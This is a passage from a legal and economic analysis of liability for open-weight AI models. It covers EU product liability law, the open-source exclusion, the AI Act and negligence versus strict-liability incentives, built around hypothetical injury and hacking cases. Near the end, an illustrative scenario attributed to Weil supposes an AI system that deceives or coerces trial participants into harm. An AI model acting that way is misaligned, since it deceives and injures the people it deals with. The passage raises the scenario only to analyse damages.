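The OpenAI study is less encouraging about filtering than *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest. One possible reason is that the model could still learn plenty from the remaining data. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for behaviour such as toxic language. They add that model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed. A releaser that wants credit for filtering should therefore be able to show that it worked.

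A company can also release a model in stages. In February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest version of its language model GPT-2 and held back the larger ones because it was worried about misuse. A company could first run a new model on its own servers, or give it only to trusted testers, and publish the weights some months later. It would see how people used the model while it could still correct faults or cancel the release. Ramakrishnan gives the example of Anthropic, which let operators of critical infrastructure use a powerful closed model before most other customers.

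Staging could matter in Case B because a few months' warning might let software companies fix the security flaw the criminal used, although the hospital would still have to install the fix. Unlike built-in safeguards, staging takes effect before anyone can tamper with the weights. But it delays the release, and a competitor may publish a similar model in the meantime.

A university laboratory couldn't afford a test like OpenAI's. Negligence law doesn't usually excuse defendants for lacking money, but it requires fewer precautions when the risk is small. A laboratory whose model is far weaker than those already available could reasonably do much less than a company releasing the strongest open model.

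### Who would pay in Case A and Case B?

If the error in Case A was in the original weights and the releaser should have found it, the app firm's failure to check probably wouldn't excuse the releaser completely. A jury could find both careless and divide the responsibility, perhaps putting more of it on the firm because it knew patients would rely on the answers. If the firm couldn't pay, the patient could collect all her damages from the releaser in states with joint and several liability, but might recover only the releaser's share in states that have abolished that rule.

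The division matters even more in Case B, because a jury might assign most of the blame to a criminal whom nobody can find. The American Law Institute recommends that a defendant who carelessly failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm also be liable for the wrongdoer's share. Not every state follows this recommendation, so two patients with identical injuries could receive very different amounts.

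The patients in Case B would first have to prove fault and causation. Their claim would be fairly strong if the releaser's tests had shown that the model could break into a hospital network once someone removed its safeguards, and the releaser published it anyway when no comparable model was available. The claim would be much weaker if the releaser had tested altered copies, released the model in stages and found that criminals could already download an equally capable model.

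## What does the EU's new product liability law do to open-source AI?

Under the EU's new product liability law, software counts as a product from 9 December 2026, while American judges are still arguing over whether it is one. Software manufacturers will be liable for harm caused by a defect even if they took all reasonable care. The law exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied as part of a business. Disputes over harm from open-weight models will therefore often be about whether the releaser published the weights as part of a business.

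### What the 1985 directive left unclear

A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its national law. The first directive on product liability, from 1985, defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity. Software on a disc fitted this definition reasonably well, but lawyers disagreed about software that was downloaded or ran on someone else's server. This uncertainty was one reason the EU replaced the 1985 directive with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024).

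In 2021 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a similar problem. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the bad advice was unrelated to the paper as a physical object. The American judges in the mushroom case had reasoned similarly.

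The old directive also exempted producers who made a product neither for an economic purpose nor in the course of business. The court read this exemption narrowly in a 2001 case about a Danish public hospital that had ruined a donated kidney by flushing it with defective fluid from a hospital pharmacy. Taxes paid for the treatment and the patient paid nothing, but the court held that this didn't make the hospital's work charitable, so the exemption didn't apply.

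### A claim under the new directive

Suppose the patient in Case A lives in Germany and the firm launches its medication app there in 2027. She must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

The app is a product under Article 4, which lists software alongside electricity and raw materials. Under recital 13 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles), AI systems are an example of software, and it makes no difference whether the software is on the customer's phone or the firm's servers. The argument that the firm provides a service, which it could make in the United States, no longer works in the EU.

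The firm is the manufacturer because it developed the app and sells it under its own name. It is liable for the whole product, including any component it built in. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so the releaser could be a second defendant unless the open-source exclusion applies.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the claimant can sue a company that stores and dispatches the product. These rules suit physical goods better than downloads. If a German firm builds an app with a Beijing developer's model that it downloaded from a public host, there may be no importer, and no company stores and ships the model as a physical product. The app firm may then be the only European defendant.

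*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists hosts among the companies that would face liability, but a platform acting as a mere intermediary is liable only if consumers can buy from traders through it, an average consumer would think the platform or someone under its authority supplied the product, and the platform then fails to name a responsible company within a month. Hugging Face is unlikely to meet the second condition, because few people who download a model from it would think that Hugging Face had trained the model.

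A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how the maker presented it, how people could foreseeably use it and who it is for. The public can expect more from an app that patients pay for to check their medicines than from a general-purpose model, particularly if the model card advises against medical use. But a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. According to recital 31, a maker can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

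Courts can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one that a claimant has already proved defective. All copies of a model are identical, so one successful claim could help everyone else harmed by the same error.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only people can claim, not companies:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
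- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

The patient can recover her medical costs and lost earnings, and compensation for pain if German law allows it. Pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves. In Case B the hospital therefore gets nothing under the directive for its lost revenue or encrypted records, though its patients may claim for their injuries.

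### How the patient would prove it

Once the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the firm to create new documents, such as a readable summary of its test results. It can also protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees a document. This is a bigger change in much of continental Europe than it would be in the United States, where parties already exchange large amounts of evidence before trial.

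The directive then sets out several presumptions, each of which the defendant may rebut.

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes | How it might arise in Case A |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant didn't disclose the evidence it had to | The product was defective | The firm withholds its records of testing |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | The firm sold medical software without the required assessment |
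| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective | The app approves a combination that any pharmacist would reject |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause such harm | The defect caused the harm | Wrong advice about a blood thinner, followed by bleeding |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the weights produced that answer |

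The presumption about excessive difficulty is the most important one for AI. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and says that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is difficult. She still has to show that a defect is likely. The obvious-malfunction rule is less certain to help her. The recitals illustrate it with an exploding glass bottle, and a firm would argue that a plausible but false sentence is not a comparable malfunction.

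### Defences, and the trouble with "control"

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market, or that the defect probably arose afterwards. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A component maker has a further defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

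A manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that a defect arose after release if the defect comes from an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. This rule is straightforward for a closed model that the developer can change at any time, but awkward for an open-weight model. Article 4 treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an Apache licence authorises anyone to modify the model. Read literally, Article 4 would make a commercial releaser liable for defects that strangers introduced by fine-tuning.

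A court would probably resist that reading. Under Recital 18, merely making it technically possible to connect another component isn't consent, and calling a releaser "in control" of copies it cannot trace stretches the ordinary meaning of "control". But the recital is about components, not modifications, and expressly permitting something goes further than making it technically possible. It is also unclear whether publishing version 2 of a model counts as being able to update version 1, since each downloader decides whether to switch.

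If several companies are liable, the patient can collect full compensation from any one of them. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what they owe her, although her own carelessness might. She normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

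Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. So the firm's terms of service can't waive her claim, and the German parliament couldn't cap the damages or give open-source companies a wider immunity than the directive does.

Some disclaimers between businesses remain valid. The Parliament had wanted to exempt small software makers when another company would be liable for the damage, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. The final text only lets a small maker of a software component agree with the company using it that the company won't seek reimbursement after paying an injured person. Such a licence clause could be valuable to a start-up that supplies a model commercially. Larger suppliers have no such express rule and must rely on national law.

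### What the open-source exclusion does

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software from the directive if it is developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". Under Recital 14, the exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research. The recital describes such software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. Neither contributing code to a project nor publishing it on an open repository counts as putting a product on the market, unless this is done in the course of a commercial activity. The directive does cover software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data that is used for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

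Under Recital 15, a manufacturer that builds free, non-commercial software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software, and the software's author is not. For example, if a company had sold a medical device containing the sabotaged version of Lasse Collin's XZ Utils and a patient had been injured, the patient could have claimed against the company under rules like these, but not against Collin.

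This makes sense when the company can choose and test components and buy insurance. It also gives companies a reason to find out who maintains the free code they depend on. But it works less well in Case A, where the manufacturer has five people and the component cost far more to develop than everything else in the app.

Even where the exclusion applies, Article 2(4) preserves other claims under national law, including negligence. A non-commercial author who knowingly published a dangerous component could still be sued, but the injured person would have to prove fault without the directive's presumptions.

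### Are bare weights software or information?

A releaser might argue that the directive doesn't cover weights published without inference code, because they are a long list of numbers and therefore information. Under recital 13, "information is not, however, to be considered a product", and the examples include e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software".

The Commission appeared to take a broad view of this exception in March 2026. A footnote in its draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) stated that "computer code itself does not constitute a product" under the liability directive, so manufacturers that supply it can't be liable under the directive. Taken literally, that would contradict Article 4, since all software consists of code. The footnote more likely concerns code as text, before anyone runs it.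 The guidance is also only a draft and concerns another law, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

The exception does not fit model weights well. People can read e-books and source code, but they can't learn about a drug such as warfarin by reading a model's parameters. A weights file is useful because a computer can run calculations with it, and recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The directive also treats design files for 3D printers as products because they control a machine, even though they too are only data.

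The directive's definition of a component also helps the patient, because it covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that a manufacturer builds into a product. That is broad enough to include model weights, even if a court would hesitate to call them software. The releaser could reply that the directive defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, so someone who makes a component that isn't itself a product is not a manufacturer. The patient has the better argument, particularly when the release includes inference code, as most releases do.

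The horseradish case raises a separate difficulty, because the patient's injury also came from bad advice. But her complaint is about an AI system that composed a dangerous answer to her question, not a text that a columnist wrote, and the directive expressly covers AI systems.

### When is a free release a commercial activity?

The directive defines making a product available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. So a free release can be commercial, but the directive doesn't explain in detail when it is.

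The Commission gives more detailed examples in its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a 2024 regulation on the security of connected products that uses almost the same definition. It approved the final version of the guidance on 27 July 2026. The guidance doesn't bind courts, and the March draft stated that it doesn't apply to other EU laws. Also, under the CRA's recitals, supplying open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise isn't a commercial activity, but the liability directive has no equivalent sentence. A judge hearing an injury claim may still find the examples useful.

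The directive doesn't cover a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and uploads it for free. Adding a donation button shouldn't change that. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that under the final CRA guidance, a donation link doesn't show an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed costs. If only donors could get the current version, however, the donation would in effect be a price.

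A **non-profit laboratory** is usually outside the directive too, since recital 14 says that supply by non-profit organisations is in principle not business-related. Its position is less certain if it earns money. The draft CRA guidance gives the example of a free browser that earns money from search engines, which isn't on the market if the organisation spends everything it earns, after costs, on its non-profit aims. The liability directive, by contrast, covers non-profits that supply software commercially, with no exception for those that spend the proceeds this way. A non-profit that sold subscriptions to a hosted model would therefore be unwise to rely on the browser example.

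The hardest case is a **company that gives weights away to support its other business**, such as a chip maker whose free models increase demand for chips. The final CRA guidance treats free software as on the market if the publisher makes money from other products or services through it. The draft's example is a free marketplace app in which users buy things. But in another of the draft's examples, the free libraries that a company publishes for users of its paid operating system aren't on the market, although they presumably make the operating system more attractive. A chip maker's model looks more like the libraries, because nothing in the file takes a payment or directs anyone to a shop.

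A court applying the liability directive might be stricter than the CRA approach. Recital 26 includes products that companies give away in a "sponsoring campaign", because such gifts still have a business character, and the kidney case shows that the court has little sympathy for economic operators who call themselves charitable. But nearly every company that publishes open-source software hopes for indirect benefits. If that hope made a release commercial, the exclusion would protect hardly anyone except hobbyists and charities, and it would make little sense for recital 14 to treat open repositories as non-commercial by default. The CRA approach is probably the better reading, but a company can't count on a court adopting it.

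A **laboratory with free weights and a paid service** is in a slightly stronger position. Under the final CRA guidance, according to Orrick, a free "community version" isn't on the market even if its code is almost identical to a paid edition. By analogy, the laboratory would be liable for its paid service but not for the weights. Oddly, the patient's claim in Case A would then depend on how the app firm got the model. She could claim against the laboratory for a defective component if the firm bought access through the laboratory's servers, but not if it downloaded the same weights and got the same wrong answer. The laboratory would lose this protection if it required users of the free version to hand over personal data for advertising.

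A **company whose licence isn't open source** can't use the exclusion, however little it charges. Meta's Llama licence isn't open source, because it sets conditions for the largest companies and forbids certain uses. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, written for the AI Act, also treat limits based on the number of users as incompatible with an open-source licence. Losing the exclusion doesn't automatically make a releaser liable. A university that released a model for research use only would fail the open-source test but could still show that it hadn't supplied the model commercially. Meta could argue that it never placed Llama 4's multimodal models on the EU market, because its terms withhold the licence for them from people and companies based in the EU. That might not persuade a court if the models were easy to download there.

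The exclusion is also in doubt for all five, because the directive refers to openly shared source code and most releasers keep their training code and data private. A strict court could therefore deny the exclusion even to a company using the Apache 2.0 license. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) raises the same problem under the AI Act. Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models would not qualify as "free and open-source" if the term required openness about training data, but very capable models might escape scrutiny if weights alone were enough.

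### What the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act require

The AI Act and the CRA set safety rules but don't determine who compensates an injured person. If a product breaks a rule meant to prevent the harm in question, it is presumed defective. Each law has its own rules for open source.

The AI Act distinguishes between AI systems, which are finished applications, and general-purpose models. Systems released under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt, but *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) points out that high-risk systems are not. High-risk systems include many medical ones. Suppliers of free tools and components also don't have to sign the written agreements that makers of high-risk systems require from other suppliers, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

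Developers of open general-purpose models are partly exempt. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation that closed developers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a model qualifies only if the developer publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use. Putting a component on an open repository doesn't in itself count as making money from it.

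The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Even if they publish the weights, developers of these models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

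A breach helps an injured person only if the rule was meant to prevent her kind of injury. A missing copyright policy would not help the patient in Case A. A company that skipped its systemic-risk tests would face a greater risk of liability if its model caused the kind of harm the tests are meant to detect, although courts would first have to accept that these duties are product safety requirements. The presumption also applies only to products within the liability directive. A claimant suing a non-commercial releaser could at most use the breach to support a claim under national law. In Germany, for example, breaching a statute meant to protect individuals can itself be a ground for damages.

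The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) concerns a product's own security, not what a model can do to other people's computers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. A company that builds free software into its product must check that software with due care, but doesn't have to make it comply with the Act separately.

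The Act also created a category called the open-source software steward, an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use without placing it on the market. Stewards have lighter duties, such as having a cybersecurity policy. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) notes that they can't be fined. A company that publishes free weights and keeps maintaining them might be a steward if the weights qualify as open-source software.

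Whether one company can be both manufacturer and steward is less clear than the guidance suggests. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that also sells products. The French text says "other than *the* manufacturer", which seems to exclude only the manufacturer of that product. Both versions have equal legal force. Fermigier observes that the July guidance is more generous than either, since it lets a company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of the free one. Companies that sell and give away the same software rely on guidance that the Commission can revise.

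### Who pays in Case A?

The patient should win against the app firm. The firm sells the app, so the open-source exclusion doesn't protect it, and the Apache license's disclaimer and the firm's own terms of service don't affect her claim. The firm can't blame the releaser either, because it is liable for the components it uses.

She may not have to prove the defect. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. That case concerned a program for hospitals, but the app does something similar for patients. If the firm never put the app through the assessment that medical devices require, it broke a rule meant to prevent this sort of injury, and the court will presume the app was defective. The CRA adds nothing here because it exempts medical devices, as the Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* confirm.

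The releaser probably isn't liable under the directive, because it published the weights free on a public host, under a licence that lets anyone use them. In that case, recital 15 places the liability on the firm. This would change if the releaser charged for the model, collected personal data in return or used it to make money from other services. It might also change if a court took a strict view of free releases made for strategic reasons, or of what counts as open source.

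In that event the patient would have to show that the original weights were defective. She could start by running her question through them. The releaser would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the fault, because an ordinary test question would have revealed it. Its better argument is that the public isn't entitled to expect reliable medical advice from a general-purpose model. If that argument failed, she could collect her full damages from the releaser, which matters because the firm may have no money. The directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance, though it allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims whom nobody else can pay.

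The patients in Case B would have a stronger claim against the maker of the hospital's software than against the model's releaser. If that software had a security hole that made it less safe than people are entitled to expect, its maker is liable in full, even though a criminal exploited the hole. The model is harder to call defective because it did what the criminal asked, and recital 46 limits foreseeable use, at least for the obvious-malfunction rule, to what "could result from lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The patients could argue that weak safeguards are a defect, but that argument fits negligence more naturally.

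### Where things stand

The original text of the new directive covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive continued to cover those placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a product placed on the market on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing the new directive's wording to "after 8 December".

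The new law's start date, 9 December 2026, has a large effect on open models because they stay in circulation. Under the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a software version reaches the market when its maker first offers it, and later downloads don't count as new releases. If courts apply the same approach to liability, models that companies published commercially before that date will remain under the old directive, whose application to software is uncertain, for as long as people download them. An app built on one of these models in 2027 would fall under the new rules, as would a substantially modified version supplied commercially.

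Many EU countries are also behind in passing national laws to implement the directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania among the countries with draft bills in June 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* later reported that Austria and Bulgaria were still drafting, Estonia expected a bill to reach parliament in September, and France had a working group. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

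A directive can't by itself impose obligations on a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, a claimant can't sue a manufacturer directly under Article 8. Judges there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant might have a claim against the state for failing to act. The national laws will also differ. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found differences in the drafts over undiscoverable defects, compensation for non-material harm and disclosure, and warned that claimants may seek out the most favourable court.

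In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people whose claims depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would have been most useful where the product liability directive doesn't apply, including in claims against people or organizations that release AI non-commercially. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

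The European Parliament debated reviving the withdrawn AI liability proposal on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development, and compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which aren't yet in force.

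The new directive already treats a company that sells AI much like a company that sells chargers, so the charger comparison slightly misidentifies the gap in the law. A revived liability act would matter more to people injured by a model released for free. Kokalari's answer doesn't help these people much, since the AI Act can lead to fines for a developer but gives them no damages.

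## In theory, does liability make a releaser spend more on safety?

In the standard economic model, liability makes a releaser spend the right amount on safety if the releaser can pay for all the harm it causes and injured people can successfully sue it. Many releasers of open-weight models fail at least one of these conditions. Liability can also affect whether a company releases a model. This effect matters more for free models than for most products, because much of the benefit of a free model goes to people who pay the releaser nothing.

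### The basic model

Suppose a developer spends an amount x on making a model safer before release. The chance that the model then causes an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and the accident does harm H. The expected harm, meaning the average over many similar releases, is p(x)H. The total cost to society is therefore

x + p(x)H

and the best level of spending is the one that makes this sum smallest. Extra precautions usually bring smaller and smaller improvements, so the developer should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected harm by only a dollar.

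If the law protected a developer from all claims, the developer would bear only x, its spending on safety, and could minimise its costs by spending nothing. Under strict liability, it pays H, the cost of the harm, after every accident, so its costs equal society's and it chooses the level of spending that is best for society. Under negligence, it pays H only if it spent too little on safety.

American courts sometimes decide whether someone took too little care using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Economists apply the formula to each extra precaution, comparing its cost with the expected harm it would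 prevent.

For example, suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and $1 million of testing and repair would cut its probability from 4% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $4 million to $1 million. Because that $3 million reduction exceeds the $1 million cost, a company that skipped the work would be negligent under Hand's formula. A company with complete protection from liability would save $1 million by skipping it. A company that is liable and can afford the damages would spend the money under either rule. Its expected costs would fall from $4 million to $2 million under strict liability, and to $1 million under negligence, where a careful company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

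Real companies have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputations. OpenAI paid for tests on deliberately altered copies of gpt-oss even though it released the model under Apache 2.0, which has an "as is" clause. The protection from such a clause is also far from complete, since bystanders can still sue. The theoretical model therefore shows the direction in which liability changes spending, but not how much a particular company will spend.

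### When the releaser can't pay

A company can't lose more than it has. If a company with assets of 30 causes an accident that does 100 in harm, it pays 30 and the victims bear the other 70. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

| Releaser's position | Expected cost if it spends nothing | Expected cost if it spends 1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete protection from claims | 0 | 1 | Spends nothing |
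| Strict liability, can pay in full | 4 | 2 | Spends 1 |
| Negligence, can pay in full | 4 | 1 | Spends 1 |
| Strict liability, assets of 30 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Spends nothing |
| Negligence, assets of 30 | 1.2 | 1 | Spends 1 |
| Strict liability, assets of 20 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Spends nothing |
| Negligence, assets of 20 | 0.8 | 1 | Spends nothing |

Under strict liability, a company with assets of 30 would not spend 1 on safety, because doing so would reduce its expected damages by only 0.9. Under negligence, it would spend the 1, because a careful company avoids liability altogether and so saves the full 1.2. A company with assets of 20 would not spend the 1 under either rule, since avoiding liability altogether would save it only 0.8. In this example, strict liability leads companies to spend the 1 if their assets are above about 33, and negligence does so if their assets are above 25.

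However, negligence can lose this advantage because victims have to prove carelessness. If a company with assets of 30 expects them to succeed less than five times in six, its expected damages fall below 1 and it will skip the testing. A company that can pay in full would still test even if victims succeeded only a third of the time.

Economists also disagree about the general result. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care takes money rather than effort. One reason is that victims can't collect money a company has already spent on testing, so they in effect bear part of the cost of testing. In the example, testing costs so little compared with the company's assets that this effect would only lower the level of assets at which strict liability starts to work from 33.3 to 33.

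Liability also gives a company less incentive to take care when some victims never sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* explains that, in the traditional model, this weakens incentives in exactly the same way as a shortage of assets. It adds that in more realistic versions, a negligence rule can lead to less care than strict liability. The comparison with a shortage of assets matters for open-weight models because they are hard to trace. If only 30% of victims could trace the harm to its source, a company with unlimited funds would have the same expected damages as one with assets worth 30% of the harm.

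For very large harms, almost every company is judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could do $200 billion of harm. It can choose between three safety programmes:

- A basic programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%.
- An advanced programme costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%.
- A comprehensive programme costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

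The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society. But the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so under strict liability the basic programme costs it the least, at $10 million plus an expected loss of $50 million.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the better programmes. His figures support this for the advanced programme. If a court would accept that programme as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than total costs of $60 million. The figures don't support his argument for the comprehensive programme, because no self-interested developer would spend $200 million to avoid costs of $60 million.

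He also mentions a practical advantage of a negligence rule. A company's lawyers can tell its executives that following the best available practice offers some protection from ruin, which they can't say under strict liability. But under either rule, a company facing a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks, because it has little left to lose and only a great success could save it.

### Whether to release the model at all

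The economist Steven Shavell distinguishes between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A driver who takes a longer, prettier route puts more pedestrians at risk, but a court will normally ask only whether he drove carefully. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* explains that under negligence, a careful person will do more of an activity until he gains nothing from doing any more, ignoring the accidents that happen despite his care. Under strict liability he would have to pay for those accidents, so he would do less.

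The most important decision of this kind for a releaser is whether to publish. Suppose publishing earns the company 1.5, perhaps through sales of other products, and the company can pay any damages in full. A careful release costs society 2, with 1 for testing and 1 in remaining expected harm. The company bears all of this under strict liability, but only the 1 for testing under negligence.

| Benefit to others | Net effect of a careful release on society | Strict liability | Negligence |
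|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 + 10 − 2 = 9.5 | No release, because the company would lose 0.5 | Release, because the company gains 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 + 0.3 − 2 = −0.2 | No release | Release |

Strict liability prevents a very worthwhile release when the benefit to others is 10, and a negligence rule permits a slightly harmful one when it is 0.3. The company ignores this benefit because it doesn't receive it. If it were fully protected from claims, it would release the model without testing it in both cases.

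Liability deters a company less if it has few assets. Shavell (2005) explains that people who can't pay for the harm they might do engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care. In the example, a company with assets of 20 would release the model untested under strict liability, because its gain of 1.5 exceeds its expected damages of 0.8. Strict liability would therefore keep out only the company that could compensate victims.

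A court could improve on the negligence result by treating the release itself as careless. Ramakrishnan finds it more natural to describe releasing a dangerous model as a lack of care than as too much of an activity. He argues that people tolerate scenic driving but don't similarly tolerate a company releasing a model despite a significant risk that it will behave dangerously. Such a ruling is realistic when a release is plainly reckless, but when the net harm is only 0.2, a jury would need very good estimates of the benefits to everyone else.

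### Benefits the releaser doesn't receive

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, favours strict liability because developers otherwise impose risks on other people without paying for those risks. He also thinks strict liability would be easier for courts to apply, since they wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

An English judge used similar reasoning in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a haystack. He thought the public would be better off without the machine if the owner's earnings from it couldn't cover the damage. That holds only if earnings roughly reflect a machine's value to the public. A company that gives its model away may earn very little from it, even if thousands of businesses use it.

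Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would have to pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. The gap is especially large for general-purpose models because they have so many uses.

In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that governments should keep strict liability for the harm and pay a subsidy for the benefits, and Weil agrees. In the example, a subsidy equal to the benefit to others would make the company choose correctly, releasing the model when that benefit is 10 and holding it back when it is 0.3.

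In practice, somebody would have to measure the benefit, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could do this for a model with so many unpredictable uses. He adds that even a generous subsidy for releasing models wouldn't stop developers from disabling useful functions. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used its information about drug doses for self-harm would make its model refuse far too many questions. In Case A, the releaser could avoid claims by training the model never to discuss drug interactions, but then the model couldn't warn a patient on warfarin against taking ibuprofen.

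Negligence also involves a hidden subsidy. *Just Strict Liability* objects that judges can in effect subsidise activities they favour by applying a lenient negligence rule to them. In the example, injured people bear the remaining expected harm of 1 so that others can enjoy benefits of 10. Society as a whole gains, but the patient in Case A could reasonably ask why she should bear the loss.

The benefits of open release are a good reason not to make releasers pay for every injury, but a much weaker reason to excuse them from testing. Skipping the testing programme saves the company 1 and adds 3 to the expected harm, however large the benefits are. A liability shield makes sense only if the company would otherwise not publish at all.

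### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary strict liability can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. He proposes awarding punitive damages, meaning money on top of the victim's compensation, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part, each of whom suffers $100,000 in harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. This risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages. A court might treat Case B as a near miss of this kind if the same model could have shut down hundreds of hospitals at once.

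Weil acknowledges that American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and that they are reluctant to award many times the compensation. In his example, punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. He argues that legislatures could change these rules, and that a jury would know more about the risk after a failure than a regulator could have known beforehand.

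Very few developers could pay an award large enough to match the risk. A developer pays only if a near miss happens. If that happened in one deployment out of ten, a $2 billion award would average $200 million per deployment, far less than the $2 billion of risk. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* summarises Weil's proposal. In the discussion of it, he also accepts that the proposal wouldn't work well if developers expected few near misses. They might even concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore award these damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

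### Does liability discourage looking for faults?

Liability gives a company a reason to find and repair faults, but also a reason not to create evidence that victims could use. Ramakrishnan compares AI developers with makers of toxic substances, who have sometimes preferred not to study the dangers. A test result may help a victim prove that the product caused her injury, and it may also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Regulators push the makers of cars and chemicals to test their products anyway, but he thinks AI developers face no comparable pressure.

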